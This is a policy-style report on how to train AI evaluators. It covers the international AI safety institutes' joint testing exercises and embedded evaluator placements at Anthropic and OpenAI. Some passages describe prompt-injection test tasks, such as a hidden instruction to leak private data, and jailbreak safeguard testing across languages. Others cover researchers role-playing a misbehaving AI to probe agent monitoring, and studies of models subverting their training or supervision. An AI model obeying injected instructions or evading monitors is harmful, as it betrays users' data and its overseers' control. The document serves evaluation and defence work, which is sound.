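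The effect on pupils was smaller than the effect on teaching, which suggests that improving a method does not improve results to the same degree. Similarly, an evaluation team might keep better logs and read more transcripts after a placement but still fail to find what a dangerous model can do.

Coaching and instruction seem to work well together. In 90% of the studies, teachers received something besides coaching, most often group training. Programmes with group training improved teaching by 0.31 standard deviations more than programmes without it, though the programmes also differed in other ways. Kraft and colleagues suggest that teachers may benefit from learning the basics before they work with a coach. A course such as ARENA could serve the same purpose for an evaluation engineer.

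In the teaching studies, the number of hours of coaching made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with Cohen and Levinthal's warning about brief exposure, but the teachers taught every day between sessions and could try out the coach's suggestions. An organisation that runs one evaluation every six months gives its staff far fewer chances to practise, so it would be risky to conclude from these studies that ten hours with an experienced evaluator would be enough.

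Coaching had smaller effects in larger programmes. In studies with fewer than 100 teachers, it improved teaching by 0.63 standard deviations and test scores by 0.28, compared with 0.34 and 0.10 in larger studies. Some of the difference may exist because small studies with disappointing results weren't published. But small programmes also usually needed only a few coaches and worked with teachers who had volunteered, while large ones had to recruit and train many coaches and work with less enthusiastic teachers. Kraft and colleagues also describe a version of a literacy programme that was designed to be cheaper to expand and had no effect. In that version, coaching was less frequent, research assistants did it, and teachers received their feedback in writing.

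The Fordham Institute's *How well does teacher coaching work as a professional development model?* reports the researchers' main recommendation, which was that coaching may work best with a small group of expert coaches and willing participants. This is a problem for AI evaluation, which has only a few hundred experienced people. If 20 of them each supervised two newcomers for six months at a time, they could train 80 people a year. Training several hundred a year at that rate would require either a large share of the field's experienced staff or supervisors who had only recently learned the work themselves. The teaching studies suggest that newly trained supervisors would have a weaker effect, though possibly still a useful one.

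### Working in pairs

A partner can also help a beginner by working beside them on the same task, which programmers call pair programming. *The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) combined experiments that compared it with working alone. Pairing improved the quality of the work slightly and had a medium effect in reducing the time taken, but it also led to a medium increase in total effort, because both people's hours count. Results varied considerably between studies, and there were signs that less favourable ones had gone unpublished.

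*Research on Pair Programming by Professionals*, a post on the practitioner blog It's Delivery Thing, reports on a 2007 experiment in which pairs of professional programmers used 84% more effort than individuals to complete the tasks correctly. At that rate, a job that takes one engineer ten hours would take a pair about 18.4 hours of combined work, or 9.2 hours each, so they would finish less than an hour sooner. On a complex system, though, pairs produced 48% more correct solutions, and most of that gain came from junior programmers.

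For an organisation that wants only the finished test, pairing is not worthwhile on easy tasks. It makes more sense when an error would have serious consequences, such as when two engineers set up the network for a hacking test or decide whether a suspicious solution counts as cheating. These experiments measured the pairs' work, but not whether the junior programmer did better alone the following month, which is what an employer would want to know about training.

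### Two years of real outbreaks

Field epidemiology is probably the closest example of a profession built around supervised practice. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started its Epidemic Intelligence Service in 1951, during the Korean War, partly because officials feared a biological attack. Officers serve for two years at the CDC or in a state or local health department. Most already have a doctorate or a professional qualification in medicine, nursing or veterinary science. After a short introductory course, they investigate real outbreaks under experienced supervisors.

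An epidemiology officer sent to investigate food poisoning after a wedding has to decide who counts as a case, find out what the guests ate, and compare those who fell ill with those who did not. The officer can learn these steps from a textbook, but during the investigation also has to judge when the evidence is good enough to close a kitchen. A supervisor can question that decision before anyone acts on it. Officers also analyse data, assess the systems health departments use to detect disease, and present their findings to other epidemiologists.

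Dozens of other countries have adapted the model, including Thailand, which began its programme in 1980 with help from the CDC and the World Health Organization. The full course usually lasts two years, most of it spent in the field, and many countries also offer a version of about three months for local health workers. Trainees do work that their health ministry needs, so the ministry benefits from its spending before they graduate.

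These programmes usually measure their success by how many people graduate, how many outbreaks they investigate and how many graduates stay in public health. Follow-ups have generally found that most graduates stay. High retention is valuable to a government that has paid for two years of training. But, as with the careers of ARENA and MATS participants, it is weak evidence that the training improved their skills, especially since some trainees are government employees who return to their old jobs.

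A government could still copy the design for AI evaluation by recruiting people who already have a relevant profession, teaching them the basics quickly and then having them work on real evaluations under supervision. Few experienced partners could take a trainee for two years, though, and a young organisation with six staff would struggle to spare one for that long.

### How far the comparison holds

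Experts in AI evaluation, like experts in laser building, rely on details they may not think to mention. But the physicists in Collins's case knew when their laser did not work, while an evaluator who elicits a model badly gets a low score that looks like a valid result. A beginner working alone may therefore never discover the mistake. This makes an experienced colleague more useful than in Collins's case, because the colleague can run the same model and say whether the score looks too low.

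Evaluators also have an advantage over the physicists because they can copy software exactly and keep transcripts of everything a model did, so an expert can examine a beginner's work remotely. Kraft and colleagues found no significant difference between coaching in person and online, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one, and ten of the 13 online studies tested versions of the same programme. Remote review seems reasonable for reading transcripts, but an evaluator who works from home is less likely to see how colleagues respond to an alert or hear them argue over whether to stop a run.

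Competition may limit what a partner will share. The most helpful British laboratory in Collins's study was a well-equipped government one that was far ahead of the universities and had little to fear from them. Even that laboratory became harder to reach as enquiries increased. In AI, a government institute might be more open than a small commercial evaluator that expects to bid against its trainees for the next contract. Confidentiality agreements with developers could prevent either from showing a trainee its most instructive transcripts.

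The biggest difference is that methods change faster in AI than in epidemiology. The basic steps of an outbreak investigation have stayed much the same for decades, so an epidemiologist can use them throughout a career. In AI, AISI gave agents open internet access before its July incident. A trainee who had learned this practice from AISI's experts would have learned something that was no longer safe with newer models.

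Some habits a trainee learns should stay useful as models change, such as distrusting a low score until someone has read the failed runs, or checking a network from the inside. Knowledge of which prompts and tools work with current models will probably go out of date sooner. A two-year placement would cover several generations of models, but few organisations can afford one. A shorter placement followed by regular contact would suit the work better, provided the trainee keeps running evaluations between sessions. For instance, the partner could spend an hour or two each month going through a recent transcript with the new team.

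## Joint testing exercises between institutes

Besides asking an experienced colleague to review its work, a team can look for its mistakes by having another organisation run the same test. In a joint testing exercise, each organisation tests the same model, records its choices and compares its score with the others'. If the scores differ, the teams go through each other's code and transcripts until they know why. They don't have to guess beforehand which details matter, as the laser builders had to, because a gap between the scores shows that at least one detail matters.

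Matching scores do not establish that the result is correct, because two teams that copied the same faulty code would get the same wrong score. In that case, only a test with an answer known in advance can reveal the error. Teams are therefore more likely to find mistakes if each prepares its own set-up before seeing the other's.

The international network of government institutes has published three joint testing exercises. They are the best public record of learning through joint testing, although the network designed them to improve test methods rather than to train anyone.

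### Three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their technical staff met every week. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the aim was to learn how to test together, so it did not matter much that two of the three benchmarks were probably saturated. The teams used two toolkits, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, partly to learn how they could work together.

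The first benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed, with 96.4% for the American team, 94.8% for the British team and 89.9% for the Singaporean team.

The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. If a model runs out of space before it states its answer, or states it in a form the software does not recognise, it gets no credit for solving the problem. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

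If Singapore's team had worked alone, it might have thought 89.9% was a reasonable score. A published result for the same model could also have made the team suspicious, but an organisation that writes its own tasks, as the cybersecurity agency would for its hospitals, has no published result to check against and can only compare its score with a partner's.

The teams got different scores on SQuAD2.0, although none of them made a mistake. This benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to test whether the model invents answers. The American team scored 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing material in an answer. The American team had spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two had given only basic instructions.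 If a regulator had set a threshold of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American team's test.

The teams could not use debugging to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, because the right amount depends on what the test is for. They discussed the trade-offs and looked at how much scores varied across prompts. A beginner who took part would have seen how much one decision about elicitation can change a result, which is hard to appreciate from a written warning.

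Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English. The members concluded that native speakers could help make the test fairer, and the next exercise took up that problem.

### Ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models' safeguards hold in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led the exercise and tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Japan and Australia repeated the tests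 in Japanese and Mandarin on their own set-ups.

Most members therefore practised judging answers more than running tests. Each institute followed Singapore's guide to mark the responses in one to three languages, then compared its marks with a language model's. On average, human markers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

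The human and automatic marks differed by more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The gap was widest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15%. The marks most often differed when the tested model began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the automatic judge accepted the warning. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named person could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The automatic judge passed the answer, but the human marker failed it because its detail and tone seemed to encourage the test.

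Some problems were found only because people from different countries marked the answers. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there, which an engineer in Singapore would have had no reason to notice.

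Human marks were also an imperfect standard. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers. The main results also come from a single run in each language. Vij and colleagues recommend clearer rules for borderline cases, several runs, and prompts rewritten for each culture instead of translated word for word.

Testing two models on all 699 prompts in one language produces about 1,400 responses to mark. At two minutes each, one person would need about 47 hours, not including any discussion of the difficult ones. Before the network first met, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) warned that collaboration requires staff time and possibly money, and that members should be clear about what they want in return. An institute with six staff might reasonably take one language and decline a second.

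Members could bring in people from outside organisations. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists researchers from five outside bodies, including a university institute and a security company. (It also lists Japan and the UK among the exercise's leaders, whereas the full report names only Singapore.) Japan did much the same. The speakers credited on a conference talk about the exercises, *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* (築地, 柏田 and colleagues, 2025), came from organisations that included the University of Tokyo, a start-up and an insurance company. Some of the experience may therefore have stayed with those organisations when the exercise ended.

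### Agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, had two parts. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and AISI led tests of hacking ability.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 leakage and fraud tasks in each of nine languages. Some asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that exposed the agent to prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A few tested whether the agent was careless, for example by asking it to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools only simulated their effects, so mistakes could not affect real people.

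Singapore again ran the main tests. The larger of the two models passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller about 23%, far below the rates in the previous exercise. These rates depend on competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed some of the harmless tasks if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% in one language has a 95% interval from about 38% to 54%, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues therefore gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

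Automatic judges did worse than before. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. In one task the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

France's institute questioned part of Singapore's design. Under its instructions, judges had to identify the type of task before deciding whether the agent had passed, although the testers already knew the type. The French team wrote simpler instructions, added a question about whether the tools had worked, and tried the new version in a complete run on another model. An experienced colleague might make this sort of criticism of a beginner's test. Korea's team varied the models' size and "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. It found that temperature had no significant effect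 and that larger models, with one exception, had higher pass rates.

The exercise also corrected some weaknesses of the previous one. Singapore used two judges instead of one and, as participants had asked, put the judges' marks on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the human markers. It collected more detailed comments on the quality of each answer.

#### The hacking tests

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. They tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on 40 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The teams agreed on a common baseline of ten attempts per task, then each changed one thing at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the agent could use. Canada, Kenya and Korea then helped analyse the results and transcripts.

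Most of the changes had little effect. Doubling Model E's limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes on Cybench, even though the model had hit that limit in about 81% of its failures. The transcripts and token counts suggested that the model kept working without making progress. An evaluator who looked only at how many runs were cut short could easily have spent the rest of the budget on longer ones. The finding applies to these two models, and a more capable one might have made good use of the extra tokens.

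Repeating the tasks mattered more. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and Model E was similarly inconsistent on 39. A team that tried each task only once could have got a noticeably different score on a second run. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that, which gives a small team some idea of when to stop repeating tasks.

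UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A better model could have worked around these faults, but they may have lowered the scores. The summary also says that Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the full report attributes the decline to Model E and gives supporting figures. The summary appears to have swapped the two models. Organisations that use such an exercise to choose settings are better off relying on the full report.

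### Exercises since July 2025

The full network does not seem to have published a fourth joint exercise. It has since turned to writing best-practice guidance, and after the network met in Seoul in July 2026, AISI announced further work on guidance for testing agents.

Two members, Singapore and Korea, have continued in a smaller group. In January 2026, Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reported a joint exercise on whether agents could finish ordinary office jobs without exposing sensitive data. The full report, from Singapore AISI (2026), followed in June and covers 12 tasks, such as adding a new employee to a company's systems, with nobody attacking the agents. None of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely, and they often finished a job after accessing information they did not need.

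The exercise is interesting for training because the institutes agreed on the tasks and the main features of the agent, but each ran the tests in its own environment. Korea therefore had to build and run a complete test, which it had not done for the main results of the network's exercises. Twelve tasks are few enough for two small teams to discuss every transcript that puzzles them.

### Britain and the United States

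The British and American institutes planned to work together before the network existed. In April 2024 their governments signed a memorandum of understanding that committed them to a common approach to testing. Campus Technology's *U.S. and U.K. to Collaborate on AI Safety Testing Frameworks* (2024) lists personnel exchanges and at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model among the memorandum's provisions. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute, according to a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

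The joint exercise on Llama 3.1, with Singapore as a third partner, appears to have met the commitment to test a public model. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, also reported that the two institutes had tested an Anthropic model together. That model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December 2024, the institutes published a similar assessment of OpenAI's o1. Both assessments began before the models' release and covered biology, hacking and software development. The published accounts describe what the models could do but include little about how the two teams divided the work or what either learned from the other.

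It is much less clear whether any staff moved between the institutes. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* described exchanges only as something the institutes would explore, and no public record seems to show that any took place under the memorandum. Short or confidential visits could have gone unreported. The memorandum is evidence that two governments wanted to exchange evaluators, but a new organisation cannot learn from it whether exchanges work.

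A newcomer should not expect to start with unreleased models. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the UK and US institutes could safely share their testing software, standards and lessons from building an institute with other members of the network. She recommends deciding case by case whether to share detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, since a leak could help criminals. By default, the institutes would not share access to models before release, because developers might stop cooperating, although they might still share some sensitive information with a trusted ally. The network's exercises kept largely within those limits by using public benchmarks, so they offer little practice in the most sensitive work.

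### Singapore's pilot for companies

Companies that only use AI have less reason to compare scores with a foreign institute. For these companies, the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit the authority had set up, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, with results published that May. The partners tested finished products, such as chatbots and document summarisers, in the setting where people would use them.

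The participants found that deciding what to test took much of the effort. Hardly any of them had suitable test data, so they had to create realistic and difficult cases. Checking only the final answer was often not enough. If a chatbot looks up a document before it replies, the tester needs to know whether it found the wrong document or misread the right one. Like the institutes, the participants found language models useful as judges, provided that people checked their scores.

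The pairing combined the companies' knowledge of their own setting with the testers' skill at measuring failures. But the testers were already specialists, so the arrangement was better suited to teaching companies how to commission a test than to training new evaluators. The pilot showed that such partnerships are feasible in several industries. It does not appear to have measured whether the companies became better at specifying or judging a test, and it had no comparison group of companies working alone.

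### Who ran the tests

The published reports on the network's exercises record who did which job, but none describes measuring participants' skill before or after.

| Exercise | Who ran tests | What other members did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Gave advice and discussed the results |
| Safeguards across languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia | Translated prompts and marked responses |
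| Leakage and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea | Wrote or translated tasks, marked responses, checked others' marks |
| Hacking, July 2025 | UK, Australia, EU AI Office | Canada, Kenya and Korea analysed results and transcripts |
| Korea and Singapore, January 2026 | Both | None took part |

Members with less testing experience mostly contributed data, translation and review, though Kenya's team also wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. Reviewing finished transcripts is useful practice in judging answers, but it teaches members little about fixing a faulty run or deciding when to stop elicitation.

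Korea's record looks most like progress. Its institute marked responses in the second exercise, ran variations in the third and then tested agents in its own environment alongside Singapore. The exercises may have helped, but the institute opened in November 2024 inside a large state research organisation, so it could have gained the same ability by hiring or borrowing engineers.

The clearest evidence is still Singapore's score on GSM8K, where a comparison exposed a fault and the team corrected it within weeks. But nobody tested whether the team would later catch a similar fault on its own, and Singapore was one of the three leaders, not a newcomer. Its experience suggests that an institute joining a future exercise could offer its translators and subject experts, but should also ask to run one language or benchmark itself and to record its score before seeing the leader's.

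## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can study its unreleased models. In the joint exercises, the institutes worked from their own offices, mostly on publicly available models. The people who took up embedded placements in 2026 came mostly from established specialist organisations, so their experience is better evidence of how companies treat outsiders than of how beginners learn.

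Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often received only the finished model, shortly before its public release, although the company's staff might have been using earlier versions for a long time. Tests of the finished model also cannot show whether the company monitors every use of it, or how staff respond to a warning. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

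### The placements of 2026

In the first placement, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving AI model, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In the summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI. Both were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA. At both companies, the visitors found weaknesses in how the developer monitored its AI agents.

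Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the team has six members. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

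OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or supervision. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines the other three assignments. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training.

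| Placement | Staff and length | Access | Payment to the evaluator | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, reported in March | One person, three weeks | Internal systems, for a test of agent monitoring | None | METR published an account; other terms unclear |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One person from each, three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff | None for METR; unclear for Redwood | A broad public summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
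| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people; length unclear | Laptops, office space, and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | None | No prior approval; redactions in narrow categories, which METR may describe |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, records and approved staff | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |
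| METR at OpenAI, agreed in November | Unclear | Saved versions of one model during training, with test and monitoring records | None | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed in November | Unclear | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Unclear | As for METR |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed in November | Unclear | Model internals during training | Unclear | Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

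"Employee-like access" can therefore mean different things. In September Altman promised it to independent evaluators, and critics said the November agreements fell short. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

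UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step. By early December Apollo was less satisfied, and its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). One of Apollo's questions is whether models have tried to subvert controls while in use by OpenAI's staff, and it could not answer that with records from part of one training run. Transluce also said it had less access than an employee.

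### What the placements show about capacity

The placements with published numbers total 15 positions, though some METR staff may have filled more than one. The two three-week exercises took a total of nine person-weeks. Apollo's pilot will take 24 person-months, more than ten times as much.

That is a heavy load for small organisations. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo's staff at about 15 to 20 in January, so unless Apollo has grown since, the OpenAI pilot takes up 30–40% of its staff. METR's six at Anthropic would be 12–29% of its January staff, and METR also has the OpenAI assessments to do. Experts who work in a developer's office also have less time for junior colleagues at their own organisations, so a sudden demand for embedded evaluators could slow the training of new evaluators.

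METR's progress report says it has hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and given full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. A contractor who has kept the test software running for a year already knows many of the ways a run can fail, and the employer has seen their work. A new organisation could recruit some of its engineers the same way.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that an evaluator with employee-level access also receives as many documents as an employee. A team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with training records and incident reports, and would have to leave some material unread. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but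 Krell replied that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord took in six evaluators, that would require 36 experienced people from a field of a few hundred, who also have to run ordinary tests. Less experienced staff could do some of the reading, such as checking that a set of incident reports is complete. An audit firm could supply the less experienced staff now, if someone on the team can recognise what is missing from a technical record.

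Placements also take the developer's time. OpenAI's staff had to accompany the summer visitors and answer their questions. A contact who leaves is hard to replace, as evaluators may have found when OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

A short visit also leaves little time for follow-up. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this. An evaluator who stays for months, or has a right to return, could repeat the attack to check the repairs.

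None of the public accounts seems to mention a beginner working beside the experts, or any attempt to measure what participants learned. The placements show that developers can give outsiders laptops, code and access to staff, at least for short periods and within limits. Nobody has yet tested whether a developer's office is a good place to train someone. It may be a poor one, because a novice would need permission from both the developer and a busy supervisor for every question.

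### Accenture and Faculty

Accenture says it has about 799,000 people and had revenue of roughly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. It already had the money and clients for an evaluation business but needed people who could evaluate models, so it bought a company that had some.

That company is Faculty, a British applied AI business whose customers include governments, defence organisations and health services. During the COVID-19 pandemic it developed an early warning system for the UK's National Health Service. Accenture calls Faculty a recognised expert in testing models for some of the world's leading AI laboratories, but the release does not name the laboratories or describe the tests. The testing could have involved weeks of elicitation by specialists or just running a fixed set of questions. A client choosing an evaluator would want to know which, and the health service work does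 not show this because forecasting from health data calls for different skills.

Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty on 16 March 2026, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). Faculty still operates under its own name. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, is now also Accenture's chief technology officer. Having someone who understands the work in a senior position at the parent firm may help Faculty obtain staff and computing, and keep managers from moving its engineers to other projects.

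Acquiring a team of evaluators is much faster than recruiting one, but it does not increase the total supply of evaluators until the acquired team starts to train others. An acquisition can also fail if the specialists leave, which is a particular risk in this field because AI companies pay so much more than other employers.

The agreement with Anthropic came on 18 September, six months after the purchase. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic expects Accenture to contribute its knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge is an advantage because a specialist who has only seen models in laboratories may not think of the ways an insurer or a hospital would misuse one by accident. The agreement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic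 moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will work with other developers in similar roles.

#### The two billion dollars

Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. These figures are expectations rather than commitments. Anthropic describes the purpose as "building capacity in this area", meaning independent evaluation, while Accenture's release refers to investment in AI safety, which could cover many other things. Because Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, part of Anthropic's $1 billion may be Accenture's fee.

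Even so, the sum is large for this field, since either company's yearly share would exceed AISI's annual budget. ABC Money calls the sum a rounding error for Accenture, whose revenue was $18.72 billion in the quarter to the end of May.

If Accenture spent half of its $200 million a year on evaluators who cost $400,000 each, including overheads, it could employ 250 people. That is close to the size of the existing field, if "a few hundred" is taken at the low end. Accenture could not hire that many experienced evaluators without taking most of those at other organisations, so it would have to train most of them. If ten of Faculty's experts each supervised two trainees for six months at a time, reaching 250 would take more than six years. Accenture could go faster by letting recent trainees supervise the next group, though quality would probably fall somewhat.

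#### Progress since September

Anthropic's update of 15 October still listed Accenture among its evaluators. Anthropic had by then divided evaluators into three tiers, and UA.News reported that METR was so far the only evaluator in the highest tier, with access close to an employee's. Accenture had been promised the same kind of access a month earlier. Its team may not have started by mid-October, or may have started with narrower access.

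In its September release, Accenture promised a dedicated team with expertise in AI, security and industry, but gave no headcount, start date or training plan. It could help other large firms considering the same step by publishing how many team members had evaluated a frontier model before they joined, and who checks the work of the rest. A report on a completed assessment would be even more useful.

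Anthropic (2025) announced in December of that year that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The training is meant to prepare them to help clients use the model rather than to evaluate it. Someone who has spent a year making Claude work well in a bank may be good at writing prompts, which is useful for elicitation, but has had little reason to try to make it fail.

### Payment and other business

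On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and no payment or other reward should depend on what it finds.

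Accenture is a listed company, so the condition on ownership raises no obvious difficulty, but the condition on other business does. The December agreement made Anthropic one of Accenture's select strategic partners and set up a joint business group focused on Claude. An earlier agreement, which also involved Amazon Web Services, provided for over 1,400 Accenture engineers to specialise in Anthropic models. These ties are hard to call insignificant, although the 30,000 staff in the later agreement are less than 4% of Accenture's workforce.

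Anthropic set a different test in its October update, which said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has $70 billion in revenue and can do a great deal of business with Anthropic without depending on it, so it could pass Anthropic's test and fail the researchers'. The researchers' stricter test seems better here, because a partner in charge of selling Claude to banks has a reason to dislike a critical report even if the parent firm would survive losing the account.

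Accenture's shares rose 6.65% in the 24 hours around the announcement, according to ABC Money. Based on the profit and earnings per share in the same article, that added roughly $7 billion to the firm's value, several times its planned investment. Other factors may have contributed, and the shares had already been rising for months. But if investors do value the relationship this highly, Accenture would risk far more than an evaluation fee by angering Anthropic.

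The letter's third condition concerns only payment that depends on the findings, so direct payment does not by itself break it. A fixed fee can still create pressure if the company under assessment decides whether to renew the contract. Anthropic accepts that the arrangement is not ideal. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic says it will pay for now, but that the money should come from pooled or government funds in the long run. Anthropic has also stressed that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, whoever checks them.

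METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, but AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is in effect free use, which is worth money to an organisation that runs thousands of tests. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Few newcomers could copy METR's funding model, because an audit firm or consultancy has to charge somebody.

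Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work can make models safer and teach outsiders a lot, but the public should not trust it as much as an independent check.

### Redactions

Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest may be unable to make its evidence public. In the summer exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not themselves say what OpenAI had removed, though they expected better terms in future.

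The later agreements are more open. METR's embedded team at Anthropic can publish without anyone's approval, and the company can ask for redactions only in defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the redaction. SecureBio, which is in a lower tier and does narrower reviews, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

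OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. A team that did not know which logs to request would depend much more on OpenAI's answer.

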